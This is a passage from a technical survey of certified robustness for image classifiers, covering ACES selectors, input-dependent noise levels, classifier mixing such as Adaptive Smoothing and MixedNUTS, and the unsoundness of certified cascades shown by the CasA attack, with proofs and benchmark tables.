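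| θ | Natural accuracy | Certified at 0.5 | Certified at 1.0 | Sent to C | Robustly sent at 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 83.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.1 | 80.0 | 32.6 | 28.2 | 45.0 | 31.8 |
| 0.2 | 75.4 | 41.2 | 35.8 | 63.8 | 47.8 |
| 0.3 | 68.8 | 44.4 | 39.2 | 78.0 | 62.8 |
| 0.4 | 62.4 | 47.6 | 40.2 | 90.2 | 76.4 |
| 0.5 | 59.2 | 48.2 | 41.8 | 96.8 | 88.0 |
| 0.6 | 57.2 | 48.8 | 42.0 | 99.8 | 97.4 |
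| 1.0 | 57.2 | 48.8 | 42.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

When θ = 0, A classifies every image and no prediction is certified, while C classifies every image when θ = 1. Raising θ from 0 to 0.1 lowers natural accuracy by 3.4 points and raises certified accuracy at radius 1.0 by 28.2 points. C classifies about 45% of the images at this threshold, so it must be nearly as accurate as A on them, although it is 26 points less accurate over the whole test set.

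The table also shows that, at a low threshold, entropy selects mostly images that C can certify. Raising the threshold only adds images to those that S̄ robustly sends to C, so the results for the added images can be calculated from the differences between rows. C's answer is correct and certified at radius 1.0 for 89% of the images robustly sent at θ = 0.1, 48% of those added between 0.1 and 0.2, 23% of those added between 0.2 and 0.3, and 8% of the rest.

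Entropy is still an imperfect selection criterion. At θ = 0.1, the composite fails to certify 14.0% of the images that C alone would certify with the correct class at radius 1.0. Some of these go to A, and for others S̄ chooses C, but that choice is not provably robust to radius 1.0. S̄ sends 45.0% of all images to C, but provably keeps only 31.8% there within a radius of 1.0 and 25.0% within 1.5.

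With only 500 images, each one counts for 0.2 percentage points, and the certified accuracy of 28.2% has a 95% margin of error of about 4 points. Comparisons between thresholds are more reliable because every row uses the same images and models.

Certification and prediction for the 500 images took about 23.8 hours on one RTX 2080 Ti graphics card, or 171 seconds per image. This covers more than 100 thresholds, since C's stored outputs are enough to recompute the selector's choices for any θ. A large accurate model adds almost no time because it runs once per image, while C runs many thousands of times on noisy copies. However, S̄ needs these noisy runs even for the images that A answers. A deployed ACES system would therefore be slow on every input, including those that get no certificate.

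ACES can be roughly compared with ACE on CIFAR-10. With σ = 0.25 and θ = 0.3, one version of ACES had a natural accuracy of 90.2% and a certified accuracy of 43.8% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. Mueller and colleagues reported that ACE, at almost the same natural accuracy, had a certified accuracy of 27.5% at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255. An ℓ∞ ball of that radius around a CIFAR-10 image fits inside an ℓ2 ball of radius (2/255) × √3072, or about 0.43, so each ACES certificate at radius 0.5 also covers it.

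Part of this lead may come from the accurate model. In ACES, that model classified 99.0% of the test images correctly, so C can make more mistakes before the composite's accuracy falls to 90%. The certificates also differ in kind, because only those of ACES have a small chance of being false.

### Why ACE and ACES favour different selectors

In ACE, a separate selection network performs much better than the entropy selector. Horváth and colleagues found the opposite in ACES, in an experiment on CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.25. To train the separate network, they ran 1,000 noisy copies of each training image through C and labelled the image positive if C classified at least a fraction η of the copies correctly. The selection network had the same architecture and noise training as C. The rows below have similar natural accuracy, and the last three columns are in percent.

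| Selector | θ | Natural accuracy | Certified at 0.25 | Certified at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.2 | 96.4 | 35.8 | 24.8 |
| Entropy | 0.3 | 94.6 | 41.6 | 29.6 |
| Network, η = 0.5 | 0.1 | 95.2 | 21.4 | 14.2 |
| Network, η = 0.95 | 0.4 | 95.4 | 26.4 | 17.0 |

The entropy selector with θ = 0.2 does better than both networks in every column. Horváth and colleagues don't explain the reversal, but the way each system certifies its selector may account for it.

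In ACE, a certificate for low entropy can be harder to get than a certificate for C's class. If the entropy is below ln 2 (about 0.69), the entropy of a fair coin, one class must have more than half of the probability. C's probabilities change continuously with the image, so the majority class cannot change between x and x′ unless some image between them has no majority class. A proof that the entropy stays below 0.69 throughout the ball therefore also proves that C's class is constant there.

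The converse is false, because C can return the same class everywhere with high entropy. With a low threshold, an entropy selector in ACE therefore requires C to be provably confident, not just to return a provably constant class. C has to learn this confidence in the same certified training that already reduces its accuracy. A separate network only needs to keep one score above a threshold, and its weights are used for nothing else.

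Smoothing removes most of this disadvantage. CERTIFY only counts how often the entropy is below the threshold, so the certificate does not depend on how complicated the entropy is as a function of the image, and there are no layer-by-layer bounds to widen. In an ImageNet test with σ = 1.0, Horváth and colleagues found that almost all noisy copies of most images led to the same choice, which gives the largest radius the sample size allows.

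The labels may also have hurt the performance of the separate network in ACES. C probably classifies its own training images better than new ones, so nearly all training images would get a positive label if only half of the copies had to be correct. Consistent with this, the composite with η = 0.5 performed exactly like C alone at every threshold from 0.3 upwards. With the stricter η = 0.95, the choices were spread over more thresholds, but the composite still did worse than with the entropy selector, which needs no labels and so avoids this problem. The experiment covered only one training method and one noise level, and better labels might narrow the gap.

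### Choosing the noise level for each input

ACES uses one noise level σ for every image. The following ImageNet results from Horváth and colleagues show why this is a limitation. All three composites have a natural accuracy of about 80%, and their certified models had the same kind of training but at different noise levels. All figures except σ and θ are percentages.

| σ | θ | Natural accuracy | Certified at 0.5 | Certified at 1.0 | Certified at 2.0 |
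|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 80.4 | 41.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 80.0 | 32.6 | 28.2 | 0.0 |
| 1.0 | 0.2 | 81.8 | 22.2 | 19.2 | 13.2 |

Low noise is best at small radii but cannot certify radii beyond 3.79σ, which is 0.95 for σ = 0.25. High noise allows larger radii but hides details that C needs for harder images. One remedy is to use high noise for images that C still recognises under it, and low noise for the others. In *Data Dependent Randomized Smoothing*, Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues (2020) chose the smoothing parameters separately for each input to improve both robustness and accuracy. Horváth and colleagues note that such methods often lose statistical soundness, citing *Intriguing Properties of Input-Dependent Randomized Smoothing* (Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann, 2021).

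A rule that assigns a noise level σ(x) to each input is open to the same objection as an uncertified selector, because each noise level defines a different smoothed classifier. The theorem of Cohen and colleagues compares the votes at x and x′ under the same σ. If the rule assigns another σ to x′, a different classifier makes the prediction there, and the certificate at x does not cover that prediction.

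Even a small change in σ can matter, because noise in many dimensions has an almost fixed length. For a CIFAR-10 image, with 3,072 colour values, the length of noise with σ = 0.5 is typically 27.7, with a standard deviation of only 0.35. Raising σ by 5%, to 0.525, raises the typical length to 29.1. Consider a base classifier that returns "cat" for every input within 28.4 of x and "dog" for every other input. With σ = 0.5, about 97% of the noisy copies of x are classified as "cat", and the usual formula gives a certified radius of 0.97. Suppose the rule assigns σ = 0.525 to an image x′ only 0.1 away. About 97% of the noisy copies of x′ are classified as "dog", so the prediction changes within the certified radius and the certificate is false.

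No trained network looks like this classifier, but smoothing certificates use only the share of votes, so they must hold for every base classifier that produces the same share. The problem grows with the size of the image. The standard deviation of the noise's length is 1/√(2d) of that length, which is 1.3% for CIFAR-10 and about 0.2% for a 224 by 224 ImageNet image. If σ changes by several times this fraction between two points in the ball, their noisy copies barely overlap, and the votes at one point no longer limit the votes at the other.

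A rule that tries several noise levels and keeps the largest radius also needs a statistical correction. With three levels and an error probability of α for each, the chance that at least one radius is false can reach 3α. Each test therefore has to use α/3, for the same reason that CERTIFY uses α/2.

The conditions for certifying a routed composite give two ways to make the choice of σ sound. Suppose the rule chooses between σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, and that at x the three smoothed classifiers return the same class with radii of 0.8, 1.3 and 1.6. The system's answer is constant within 0.8 of x, whichever levels the rule assigns there. This needs no proof about the rule, but it gives up the larger radii that motivated the choice of σ. Keeping them requires a proof that the rule itself is stable. If the rule provably assigns σ = 1.0 to every input within 1.2 of x, the certified radius is 1.2,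 the smaller of that distance and the classifier's radius of 1.6. Smoothing the rule with a fixed amount of noise, as ACES does with its selector, would be one way to obtain such a proof.

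## Mixing the two models' probabilities

A routed composite needs a proof about its selector because the answer can jump from one model to the other. A mixture has no such switch. Both models process every input, and the composite adds their outputs in set proportions. Bai, Anderson and Sojoudi (2023), in *Mixing Classifiers to Alleviate the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off*, proposed a mixture that works with any two trained models. Let gᵢ(x) be the probability that the accurate model gives to class i, and hᵢ(x) the probability that the certified model gives to it. The mixture returns the class with the highest value of

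(1 − α)·gᵢ(x) + α·hᵢ(x).

Here α is the weight of the certified model, not the error probability it denotes in smoothing. At α = 0 the composite is the accurate model, and at α = 1 it is the certified one. Neither model needs retraining, and a user can change α at any time.

### Origin in locally biased smoothing

The formula grew out of a method for two-class problems. In *Certified Robustness via Locally Biased Randomized Smoothing*, Anderson and Sojoudi (2022) argued that smoothing with unbiased noise relies on the assumption that smooth decision boundaries make a classifier robust, and that this assumption reduces accuracy. Unbiased noise also has no effect on a linear classifier, since the majority vote over the noisy copies matches the original answer.

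Locally biased smoothing instead shifts the input in one direction. To a first-order approximation, the best direction is towards the true class. The true class is unknown at test time, so a second classifier, the direction oracle, supplies a guess. If the sign of a score g(x) decides the class and the oracle's answer h(x) is +1 or −1, the new score is

g(x) + γ·h(x)·‖∇g(x)‖.

The last factor is the size of the gradient, so a shift of length γ can move the score by roughly γ‖∇g(x)‖. For example, if the score is −0.1, the gradient has size 2 and γ = 0.1, an oracle answer of +1 raises the score to 0.1 and flips the decision. This calculation needs no random sampling, and Anderson and Sojoudi derived certified radii in closed form.

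Their oracle was a nearest-neighbour classifier, which returns the label of the closest training image. Such classifiers are fairly robust but weak. On CIFAR-10 they get only about 35% of unmodified images right, while an adversarially trained network can get 50% right under attack. Bai and colleagues therefore used a robust neural network as the oracle. They also extended the formula to many classes and normalized it, so that a steep gradient could not inflate the score of one class:

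[gᵢ(x) + γ·R·hᵢ(x)] / (1 + γ·R).

They tried the constant R = 1 and three versions of R based on gradients. The constant gave the best combination of natural accuracy and accuracy under attack, probably because a gradient measures a network's steepness only at x, and an attacker can move to a nearby point where the network is much steeper. With R = 1, the formula is the mixture above with α = γ/(1 + γ).

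### The margin lemma

A network computes raw scores, often called logits, and then converts them into probabilities. Mixing raw scores would give the accurate model unlimited influence. Suppose the certified model has weight α = 0.9 and scores "cat" 8 higher than "dog". If an attack makes the accurate model score "dog" 100 higher than "cat", the mixture also scores "dog" higher, because 0.9 × 8 − 0.1 × 100 = −2.8. A large enough gap in the accurate model's scores can do this for any α below 1. Two probabilities differ by at most 1, so when probabilities are mixed, the accurate model can add at most 1 − α = 0.1 to the lead of "dog" over "cat". Mixing probabilities also worked better in tests on three pairs of networks.

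The published formula takes the logarithm of the mixed probabilities, which does not change the winning class. Standard attack programs are designed for raw scores. Giving them probabilities instead can flatten the gradients they follow, which would make the mixture look more robust than it is.

Let y be the certified model's answer at x. The certified model holds a margin of μ throughout the perturbation ball if h_y(x′) ≥ hᵢ(x′) + μ for every x′ in the ball and every class i other than y. The central lemma of Bai and colleagues is:

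If α ≥ ½ and h holds a margin of (1 − α)/α throughout the ball, the mixture returns y throughout the ball.

For the proof, take any x′ in the ball and any other class i. The mixture's value for y exceeds its value for i by

(1 − α)(g_y − gᵢ) + α(h_y − hᵢ),

with all probabilities taken at x′. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so g_y − gᵢ is at least −1. By assumption, h_y − hᵢ is at least (1 − α)/α. The sum is therefore at least −(1 − α) + (1 − α) = 0, and class i cannot overtake y. The two classes can tie in the extreme case, so a careful certifier should demand slightly more than this margin.

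The required margin is 0.67 for α = 0.6, 0.33 for α = 0.75 and 0.11 for α = 0.9. At α = ½ it is 1, which only a completely confident model could reach, and below ½ no certificate is possible.

The lemma cannot be improved without some knowledge of g. Take α = 0.75 and suppose that at some x′ the certified model gives "cat" 0.6 and "dog" 0.3, a gap of 0.3 where the lemma requires 0.33. If the accurate model gives "dog" a probability of 1 there, "cat" gets 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.45 and "dog" gets 0.75 × 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.475, so the mixture returns "dog". Observing g at x does not help, since an unconstrained network's output may be quite different a tiny distance away. If g also provably ranks y first throughout the ball, however, the mixture returns y for any α.

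### Certified radii

The lemma reduces certification of the mixture to a statement about h alone. Suppose that the probability hᵢ is Lipschitz with constant Lᵢ in the chosen norm. After a change of size r, the gap between y and i has shrunk by at most (L_y + Lᵢ)·r. Requiring that it still be at least (1 − α)/α gives the certified radius

minimum over i ≠ y of [α(h_y − hᵢ) + α − 1] / [α(L_y + Lᵢ)],

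with the probabilities taken at x. If the smallest gap is 0.6, all Lipschitz constants are 1 and α = 0.75, the radius is (0.45 − 0.25)/1.5 = 0.133. For h alone it is 0.6/2 = 0.3. The radius reaches zero when α falls to 1/(1 + 0.6) = 0.625.

The Lipschitz constants here are those of the probabilities, not the raw scores, so the certified radius depends on how scores are converted to probabilities. For example, a two-class network h with 1-Lipschitz scores of 2.1 and 1.4 has a certified radius of 0.49 on its own. Its probabilities are only 0.67 and 0.33, so at α = 0.75 it barely meets the required margin and almost no radius remains. If a designer multiplies both scores by 10 before the conversion, h keeps the margin as long as the original scores differ by at least 0.07. The mixture then has a radius of (0.7 − 0.07)/√2, or about 0.45. But scaling up the scores also makes h confident in its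 wrong answers, so g can no longer correct them.

For smoothed models and the ℓ2 norm, Bai and colleagues prove a larger radius. Here hᵢ(x) is the average probability that a base network gives to class i over noisy copies of x, with noise level σ. If y′ is the runner-up, the radius is

(σ/2)·[Φ⁻¹(α·h_y) − Φ⁻¹(α·h_y′ + 1 − α)].

The proof rescales the base network's outputs by multiplying the probability of y by α, and multiplying every other probability by α and adding 1 − α to the result. The averages of these rescaled outputs are smoothed functions with values between 0 and 1, so Φ⁻¹ of each is 1/σ-Lipschitz. Therefore, α·h_y stays at least as large as α·hᵢ + 1 − α within the stated radius, which is equivalent to the lemma's condition.

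With σ = 0.5, h_y = 0.9, h_y′ = 0.05 and α = 0.9, this radius is 0.48, compared with 0.73 for h alone. The general Lipschitz formula gives 0.23 for the same mixture, because it uses the constant √(2/π)/σ, which holds for any smoothed model.

The smoothed formula also limits the radius to at most σΦ⁻¹(α), however confident the certified model is, because h_y is at most 1 and h_y′ is at least 0. For α = 0.9 the limit is 1.28σ, while a smoothed model on its own can reach about 3.8σ with 100,000 samples. To allow a radius of 2σ, α must be at least 0.977, and then g can change the answer only when h is almost undecided.

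### A certified mixture returns the certified model's answer

The lemma also applies at the centre of the ball, so the mixture predicts the same class as h whenever it has a certificate. The accurate model, g, can therefore correct h's errors only on inputs where the mixture has no certificate.

Suppose α = 0.75 and the image shows a cat. The certified model gives "dog" 0.5 and "cat" 0.4, and the accurate model gives "cat" 0.98. The mixture gives "cat" at least 0.54 and "dog" at most 0.38, so its answer is correct. That answer has no certificate, because "dog" leads by only 0.1 in the certified model. An attacker who fools the accurate model can change the mixture's answer to "dog" without changing the certified model's output.

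As with routing, the mixture's certified accuracy cannot exceed that of h at the same radius, because every certificate for the mixture requires h's prediction to be constant in the ball. Each certificate also requires a margin that h alone would not need, so mixing loses the certificates for inputs on which h is stable but not confident. But the mixture's certificate covers the whole composite without a separate proof for a selector.

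Mixing is a form of routing when the accurate model g assigns probability 1 to its preferred class j. The mixture then returns j if h_y − h_j is below (1 − α)/α, and otherwise returns y, the class that the certified model h ranks first. The selector is thus a test of h's confidence, much like the entropy selectors in ACE and ACES. When both models give graded probabilities, the mixture can return a class that neither ranks first. For example, let α = 0.6, and suppose g gives three classes probabilities of 0.55, 0 and 0.45, while h gives them 0, 0.55 and 0.45. The mixture returns the third class, with probability 0.45.

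### Certified measurements

Bai and colleagues measured certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 with ℓ2 radii. The accurate model had a natural accuracy of 97.25%, and h was a smoothed model with a high noise level. They chose α so that the mixture had the same natural accuracy as a second smoothed model with less noise. The comparison therefore tests whether adding an accurate model works better than lowering the noise.

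With the smoothed-model formula, lowering the noise was better, and the plain smoothed model certified more images than the mixture. With the looser Lipschitz formula, the plain model certified more images at small radii and the mixture certified more at large ones. In *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing*, Bai, Anderson and colleagues (2023) found the same pattern with an accurate model that had a natural accuracy of 98.50% and output only its predicted class. By adjusting α and the noise level together, they could choose the radius at which the mixture did best under the Lipschitz formula without changing its natural accuracy.

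They attribute the weaker result to low confidence, since a smoothed model under a large attack may be right by only a small margin. The upper limits on the radius are consistent with this. Under the Lipschitz formula, mixing at α = 0.9 lowers the largest possible radius by 11%, which a higher noise level easily offsets. Under the smoothed formula, it lowers the limit from several σ to 1.28σ.

Bai and colleagues conclude that Lipschitz models suit mixing better than smoothed ones. The evidence is thin, because the "Lipschitz model" in both comparisons was a smoothed model with a deliberately looser certificate. Neither comparison tested a network with Lipschitz layers, whose probabilities may be much less confident. The radii are also estimates, because they were calculated directly from average probabilities over 10,000 noisy copies. A sound certifier would need a lower confidence bound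 for h_y and an upper one for h_y′.

### Accuracy under attack with a fixed weight

Most measurements of mixtures are empirical. In these experiments h is an adversarially trained network without certificates.

The basic experiment used two ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. The attack was 20-step projected gradient descent (PGD), which follows the gradient in small steps while staying within that radius. As α rose past 0.5, the mixture's accuracy under attack jumped from near zero to more than 30%, about two-thirds of h's accuracy under attack. The mixture's natural accuracy fell much more slowly.

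The two models' confidence explains this. The table from Bai and colleagues shows each model's accuracy and the average gap between its two highest probabilities. In the attacked rows, the attack targeted the model being measured.

| Model | Images | Accuracy | Gap when correct | Gap when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| g | unmodified | 95.28% | 0.982 | 0.698 |
| g | attacked | 0.10% | 0.602 | 0.998 |
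| h | unmodified | 83.53% | 0.854 | 0.434 |
| h | attacked | 44.17% | 0.768 | 0.635 |

The median of h's gap is 0.933 when h is right under attack and 0.378 when it is wrong on an unmodified image. At α = 0.6, the lemma's threshold of 0.67 lies between these medians, so g can overturn most of h's mistakes on unmodified images but few of its correct answers under attack. The high median under attack also explains the jump near α = 0.5, because at α = 0.52 g already cannot overturn h's answer on half of the attacked images that h gets right.

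These gaps come from one attack, and another attack might produce smaller ones. But the result does not seem to depend on hiding gradients from the attacker. Above α = 0.55, attacks on g or h alone were less effective than attacking the mixture directly, as expected if the mixture's gradients are informative.

Mixing also compared well with retraining. TRADES is a form of adversarial training with an adjustable weight on robustness. Bai and colleagues mixed two TRADES networks, one with no weight on robustness and one with the standard weight. At the same natural accuracy, the mixture withstood more attacks than single networks trained with intermediate weights. Another training method, which adapts the attack size to each image, matched the mixture at one point on the trade-off, with 89.19% natural accuracy and 53.73% accuracy under PGD. The mixture has the advantage of using two networks'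 computation. A TRADES network enlarged to the same size did no better than the original, but it was trained on the original schedule, which may not have suited a larger network.

### Adaptive Smoothing

A fixed α is a compromise, since g is better on unmodified images and h is better on images altered to fool g. If the attacker targets only h, g often classifies the altered image correctly, because the two models have different weaknesses. Adaptive Smoothing, the second paper's design, therefore uses a small network to set α(x) for each input.

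Bai and colleagues first prove that some function α(x) makes the composite correct whenever either model is correct, provided that images with different labels are far enough apart that their perturbation balls do not overlap. They set α(x) to 0 where g is right and to 1 elsewhere. The result has little bearing on practice, because computing this function requires the true label and the same assumption also guarantees that a perfect classifier exists.

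The mixing network is a modified ResNet-18 that takes intermediate features from both models as input, while the weights of both models stay fixed. Its design comes from a detector of adversarial examples. Other researchers had reduced that detector's success rate to nearly zero by attacking the classifier and the detector together, so the mixing network's training included attacks on the whole composite.

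A certificate can still hold when α varies with the input. The lemma's proof treats each point x′ separately, so it applies as long as h's margin at each x′ is at least (1 − α(x′))/α(x′). This requirement becomes stricter as α falls, so it is enough to know a lower bound α_min on the mixing network's output throughout the ball and certify the mixture as if α were fixed at α_min. No upper bound is needed, because putting more weight on h cannot move the mixture away from h's answer.

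The simplest way to get a lower bound on α is to restrict the mixing network's output range. For their best models, Bai and colleagues restricted α to between 0.96 and 1 on CIFAR-10. For two models on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, the ranges were 0.84 to 0.99 and 0.815 to 0.915. With a lower bound of 0.96, h needs a margin of only 0.042. In principle, a certifier could instead bound the network's output separately for each ball, as ACE does with its selector, which would permit a wider range. In practice, none of Bai and colleagues' models has certificates, because h was only adversarially trained.

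Without a certificate, the mixing network is an obvious target, since an attacker who lowers α hands the decision to g. Bai and colleagues tested four attacks:

- **A:** PGD with the gradients of g and h but not those of the mixing network.
- **B:** PGD with the gradients of the whole composite.
- **C:** AutoAttack, a stronger combination of four attacks, with the gradients of the whole composite.
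- **D:** AutoAttack with an added objective that pushes α down.

They trained separate mixing networks against A, B and C. Training against C used only the two gradient-based attacks in AutoAttack that are fastest to run, and included a randomly weighted term that lowers α. The networks had the full range from 0 to 1 during training, so that the attacks could exploit them fully. The CIFAR-100 results, in percent, were:

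| Mixing network trained against | Natural | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 83.99 | 40.04 | 30.59 | 23.54 | 23.78 |
| B | 83.96 | 39.80 | 34.48 | 26.37 | 26.17 |
| C | 80.90 | 39.26 | 38.92 | 32.94 | 32.80 |

On its own, h had an accuracy of 69.17% on clean data, 40.86% under PGD and 36.98% under AutoAttack. The mixing network trained against attack A preserved almost all of h's robustness to A but lost more than 13 points under AutoAttack, so its apparent robustness depended largely on the attack used in the evaluation. Training against C reduced the loss to about 4 points. Attack D was hardly stronger than C, perhaps because C already uses the mixing network's gradients. D's small advantage is therefore weak evidence that no better attack on α exists.

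On CIFAR-10, with a TRADES network as h, the loss of robust accuracy was greater. The composite trained against C raised natural accuracy from 84.92% to 91.51%, but accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 53.09% to 42.78%.

A constant α provides much of the benefit of mixing. In another CIFAR-10 test, Bai and colleagues adjusted every composite to a natural accuracy of 90%. Accuracy under PGD was 52.6% with a constant α and 55.7% with the best mixing network. The mixing network therefore adds about 3 points, but it is also a third network that an attacker can exploit.

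### MixedNUTS

*MixedNUTS* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) omits the mixing network and instead adjusts h's confidence to widen the difference between h's large gaps on correct answers and its small gaps on mistakes. The accurate model outputs only its top class, so the composite follows the routing rule above.

MixedNUTS transforms h's raw scores before converting them into probabilities:

1. Shift and scale the scores of each image to mean 0 and variance 1.
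2. Add a constant c, usually negative, and apply a smooth function that pushes negative values close to zero and leaves large positive ones almost unchanged.
3. Raise the size of each result to a power p, keep its sign, and multiply by s.

For CIFAR-100, c was −2.14, p was 3.57 and s was 0.612. If one class has a normalized score of 5 and the others are near zero, its score becomes about 26 and its probability is almost 1. If two classes have scores of 3.2 and 3.0 and the other 98 are near zero, the two scores become about 0.43 and 0.16, and the gap between their probabilities is only 0.004. The composite used α = 0.986, which gives a threshold of 0.014. The gap in the first case is above the threshold, so the certified or robust model determines the prediction. The gap in the second is below it, so the accurate model can change the prediction if it ranks the runner-up higher.

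Bai and colleagues also used the lemma to choose the parameters. They recorded h's outputs on unmodified images that it got wrong and on attacked images that it still got right. For each of 512 combinations of s, p and c, they set α so that 98.5% of the correct answers under attack (99% on ImageNet) had gaps above the lemma's threshold. They then kept the combination for which the fewest mistakes on unmodified images had gaps above that threshold. The search takes seconds once the attacks have run, and it does not involve g, so a user can replace the accurate model without repeating the search.

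The empirical results below, in percent, compare each design with the robust model it used. "Attacked" means accuracy under AutoAttack, which Bai and colleagues adapted for MixedNUTS.

| Dataset | Composite | h natural | h attacked | Composite natural | Composite attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Adaptive Smoothing | 93.25 | 70.69 | 95.23 | 68.06 |
| CIFAR-10 | MixedNUTS | 93.27 | 71.07 | 95.19 | 69.71 |
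| CIFAR-100 | Adaptive Smoothing | 75.22 | 42.67 | 85.21 | 38.72 |
| CIFAR-100 | MixedNUTS | 75.22 | 42.67 | 83.08 | 41.80 |
| ImageNet | MixedNUTS | 78.92 | 59.56 | 81.48 | 58.50 |

The accurate models had natural accuracies of 98.50%, 91.38% and 86.18% on the three datasets, and 0% under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-100, where both composites used the same robust model, MixedNUTS gained 7.86 points of natural accuracy and lost 0.87 points under attack, while Adaptive Smoothing gained 9.99 and lost 3.95. The composites closed much less of the natural accuracy gap between the robust and accurate models on ImageNet than on CIFAR-100.

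Gradient-based attacks on MixedNUTS need care because g reports only its preferred class, which leaves no useful gradient, and the transformation of h flattens gradients too. Bai and colleagues therefore gave the attack a smooth substitute that used g's ordinary probabilities and mostly bypassed the transformation. When the attack used gradients through the transformation instead, the measured accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 41.80% to 42.97%, which is slightly higher than that of h alone. With the substitute, the gradient-free part of AutoAttack found no further failures, which suggests that hidden gradients no longer distorted the result.

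The parameters were chosen using 1,000 test images, which might have raised accuracy on those images. On CIFAR-100, accuracy was no lower on the remaining images. On ImageNet, accuracy under attack was 57.93% on the remaining images and 60.80% on those 1,000, a difference that may reflect the small number of images per class.

All of these results are empirical. Bai and colleagues note that the earlier certificates also apply to MixedNUTS. However, the margin has to hold for the transformed model, and a Lipschitz certificate requires the Lipschitz constants of that model's probabilities. Raising scores to a power of 3.57 can make these constants much larger. For a smoothed h, the formula requires an average over noisy copies, and transforming such an average generally doesn't produce another one. A designer could avoid this problem by transforming the base network's scores on each noisy copy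 and then averaging the resulting probabilities.

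## Using the certificate itself as the switch

A cascade uses the certificate itself as the selector. It tries its models in a fixed order and returns the answer of the first one that has a certificate for the input. This seems to avoid both the proof about the selector that routing needs and the wide-margin certified model that mixing needs.

Wong, Metzen and colleagues (2018), in *Scaling provable adversarial defenses*, proposed cascades because the robustness penalty in certified training pushed many filters to exactly zero, wasting much of their networks' capacity. They trained several networks in turn, each on only the training images that no earlier network could certify at radius ε. At test time, the cascade returns the first certified class, or reports "no certificate" if no network can certify one.

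Their best single network had a certified accuracy of 53.9% on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, and the cascade's reported certified accuracy was 63.6%. Natural accuracy fell from 68.3% to 64.1%, probably because the cascade passed on some images that the first network had classified correctly but not certified, and later networks misclassified them.

### Why sound members can make an unsound cascade

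The cascade can be unsafe even though every answer comes with a valid proof, because each proof covers only one member. A certificate for member M₁ at x does not guarantee that M₁ has a certificate at every other point of the ball, and the cascade's answer at those points also depends on whether it does.

Mangal and colleagues turn this gap into a proof that a cascade can be unsound even if all its members are sound. They construct two members and two inputs, x and x′, at most ε apart:

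- At x, M₁ has no certificate, and M₂ has one for class y. The cascade returns y and certifies it.
- At x′, M₁ has a certificate for a different class, y′. The cascade returns y′.

Both members can be sound here. M₁'s certificate at x′ covers x, so M₁ must also return y′ at x, but possibly without a certificate. M₂'s certificate at x covers x′, so M₂ still returns y at x′, but the cascade does not use M₂ at that point.

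A one-dimensional example with ε = 0.1 shows how this happens. M₁ returns "cat" below 0.42 and "dog" above it, and M₂ always returns "cat". Suppose both certifiers are exact, so they issue a certificate exactly when the model's output is the same everywhere within 0.1 of the input. At 0.50, M₁ is only 0.08 from its boundary and has no certificate, so the cascade returns M₂'s certified "cat". At 0.55, M₁ is 0.13 from its boundary and certifies "dog". The cascade therefore has a boundary at 0.52, where neither member has a boundary. Every certificate it issues between 0.42 and 0.62 is false because this boundary is less than 0.1 away. The false certificates above 0.52 come from M₁, so even the first member's certificates can be false for the cascade.

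Mangal and colleagues analyse a version that returns the last member's answer when no member has a certificate, whereas the original algorithm returns no class. The difference does not affect the proof, because both conflicting answers have certificates.

### One certified and one accurate model

A cascade of a certified model C and an accurate model A uses C's prediction wherever C has a certificate of radius ε, and A's prediction everywhere else. This is a routed composite whose selector S(x) is 1 exactly when C's certification succeeds at x. A certificate for C at x does not guarantee that S is also 1 at neighbouring inputs.

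Suppose C is a Lipschitz network with a certified radius of 0.49 at x, and the cascade uses ε = 0.3. C answers, and the cascade claims a radius of 0.3. If an attacker moves the image by 0.2 towards C's decision boundary, C's radius can fall to 0.29. C would still return the same class, but its radius is now below ε, so A answers instead. To change the cascade's answer, the attacker needs a total change to x of at most 0.3 that both removes C's certificate and fools A, which is often easy if A had only standard training. C alone would have kept its answer under any change of that size.

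This attack can succeed only on images where C's radius is less than 2ε, at least for certifiers like this one. A repair can use that limit, but the limit also means that a cascade's certificates are weakest for images that C only just certifies.

### The CasA attack

Mangal and colleagues built an attack, CasA, to find out how often real cascades fail. It searches for the situation in their proof. Let y be the cascade's answer at x. CasA first lists the members that return a class other than y at x. It can ignore a member that returns y, because a sound member that returns y at x cannot certify a different class at a point within ε of x. The last member is always on the list, since it may answer without a certificate.

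For each listed member Mᵢ except the last, CasA looks for a change δ of size at most ε that maximizes

1[Mᵢ certifies x + δ] + Σ_{k<i} (1 − 1[M_k certifies x + δ]),

where 1[…] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The maximum is reached when every earlier member loses its certificate and Mᵢ has one, so that the cascade returns Mᵢ's class. For the last member, the attack replaces the first term with a loss that rewards any class other than y.

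Running the certifier at every step would be slow, so the attack normally uses substitutes for it. It raises Mᵢ's score for its preferred class and pushes the earlier members towards equal scores for all classes, where certification tends to fail. On one cascade for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the substitutes cut the time for a batch of 32 images from 4.34 minutes to 0.06 minutes. They also made the attack slightly weaker, leaving an accuracy of 7.67% instead of 4.93%.

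Mangal and colleagues ran 100 steps of this attack on the networks Wong and colleagues published. In the table, "false" is the share of the cascade's correct and certified answers for which CasA found a counterexample. All figures except the radii are percentages.

| Dataset | Radius | Network | Best member, certified | Cascade, claimed | False | Cascade, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ℓ∞ 0.1 | small, exact bounds | 95.54 | 96.33 | 88.71 | 11.17 |
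| MNIST | ℓ∞ 0.3 | small | 56.21 | 65.41 | 88.87 | 7.67 |
| MNIST | ℓ2 1.58 | small, exact bounds | 43.52 | 75.58 | 44.72 | 43.46 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ 2/255 | small | 46.43 | 56.65 | 11.51 | 50.13 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ 8/255 | small | 20.58 | 28.32 | 16.00 | 23.79 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 36/255 | large | 50.26 | 58.72 | 2.70 | 57.17 |

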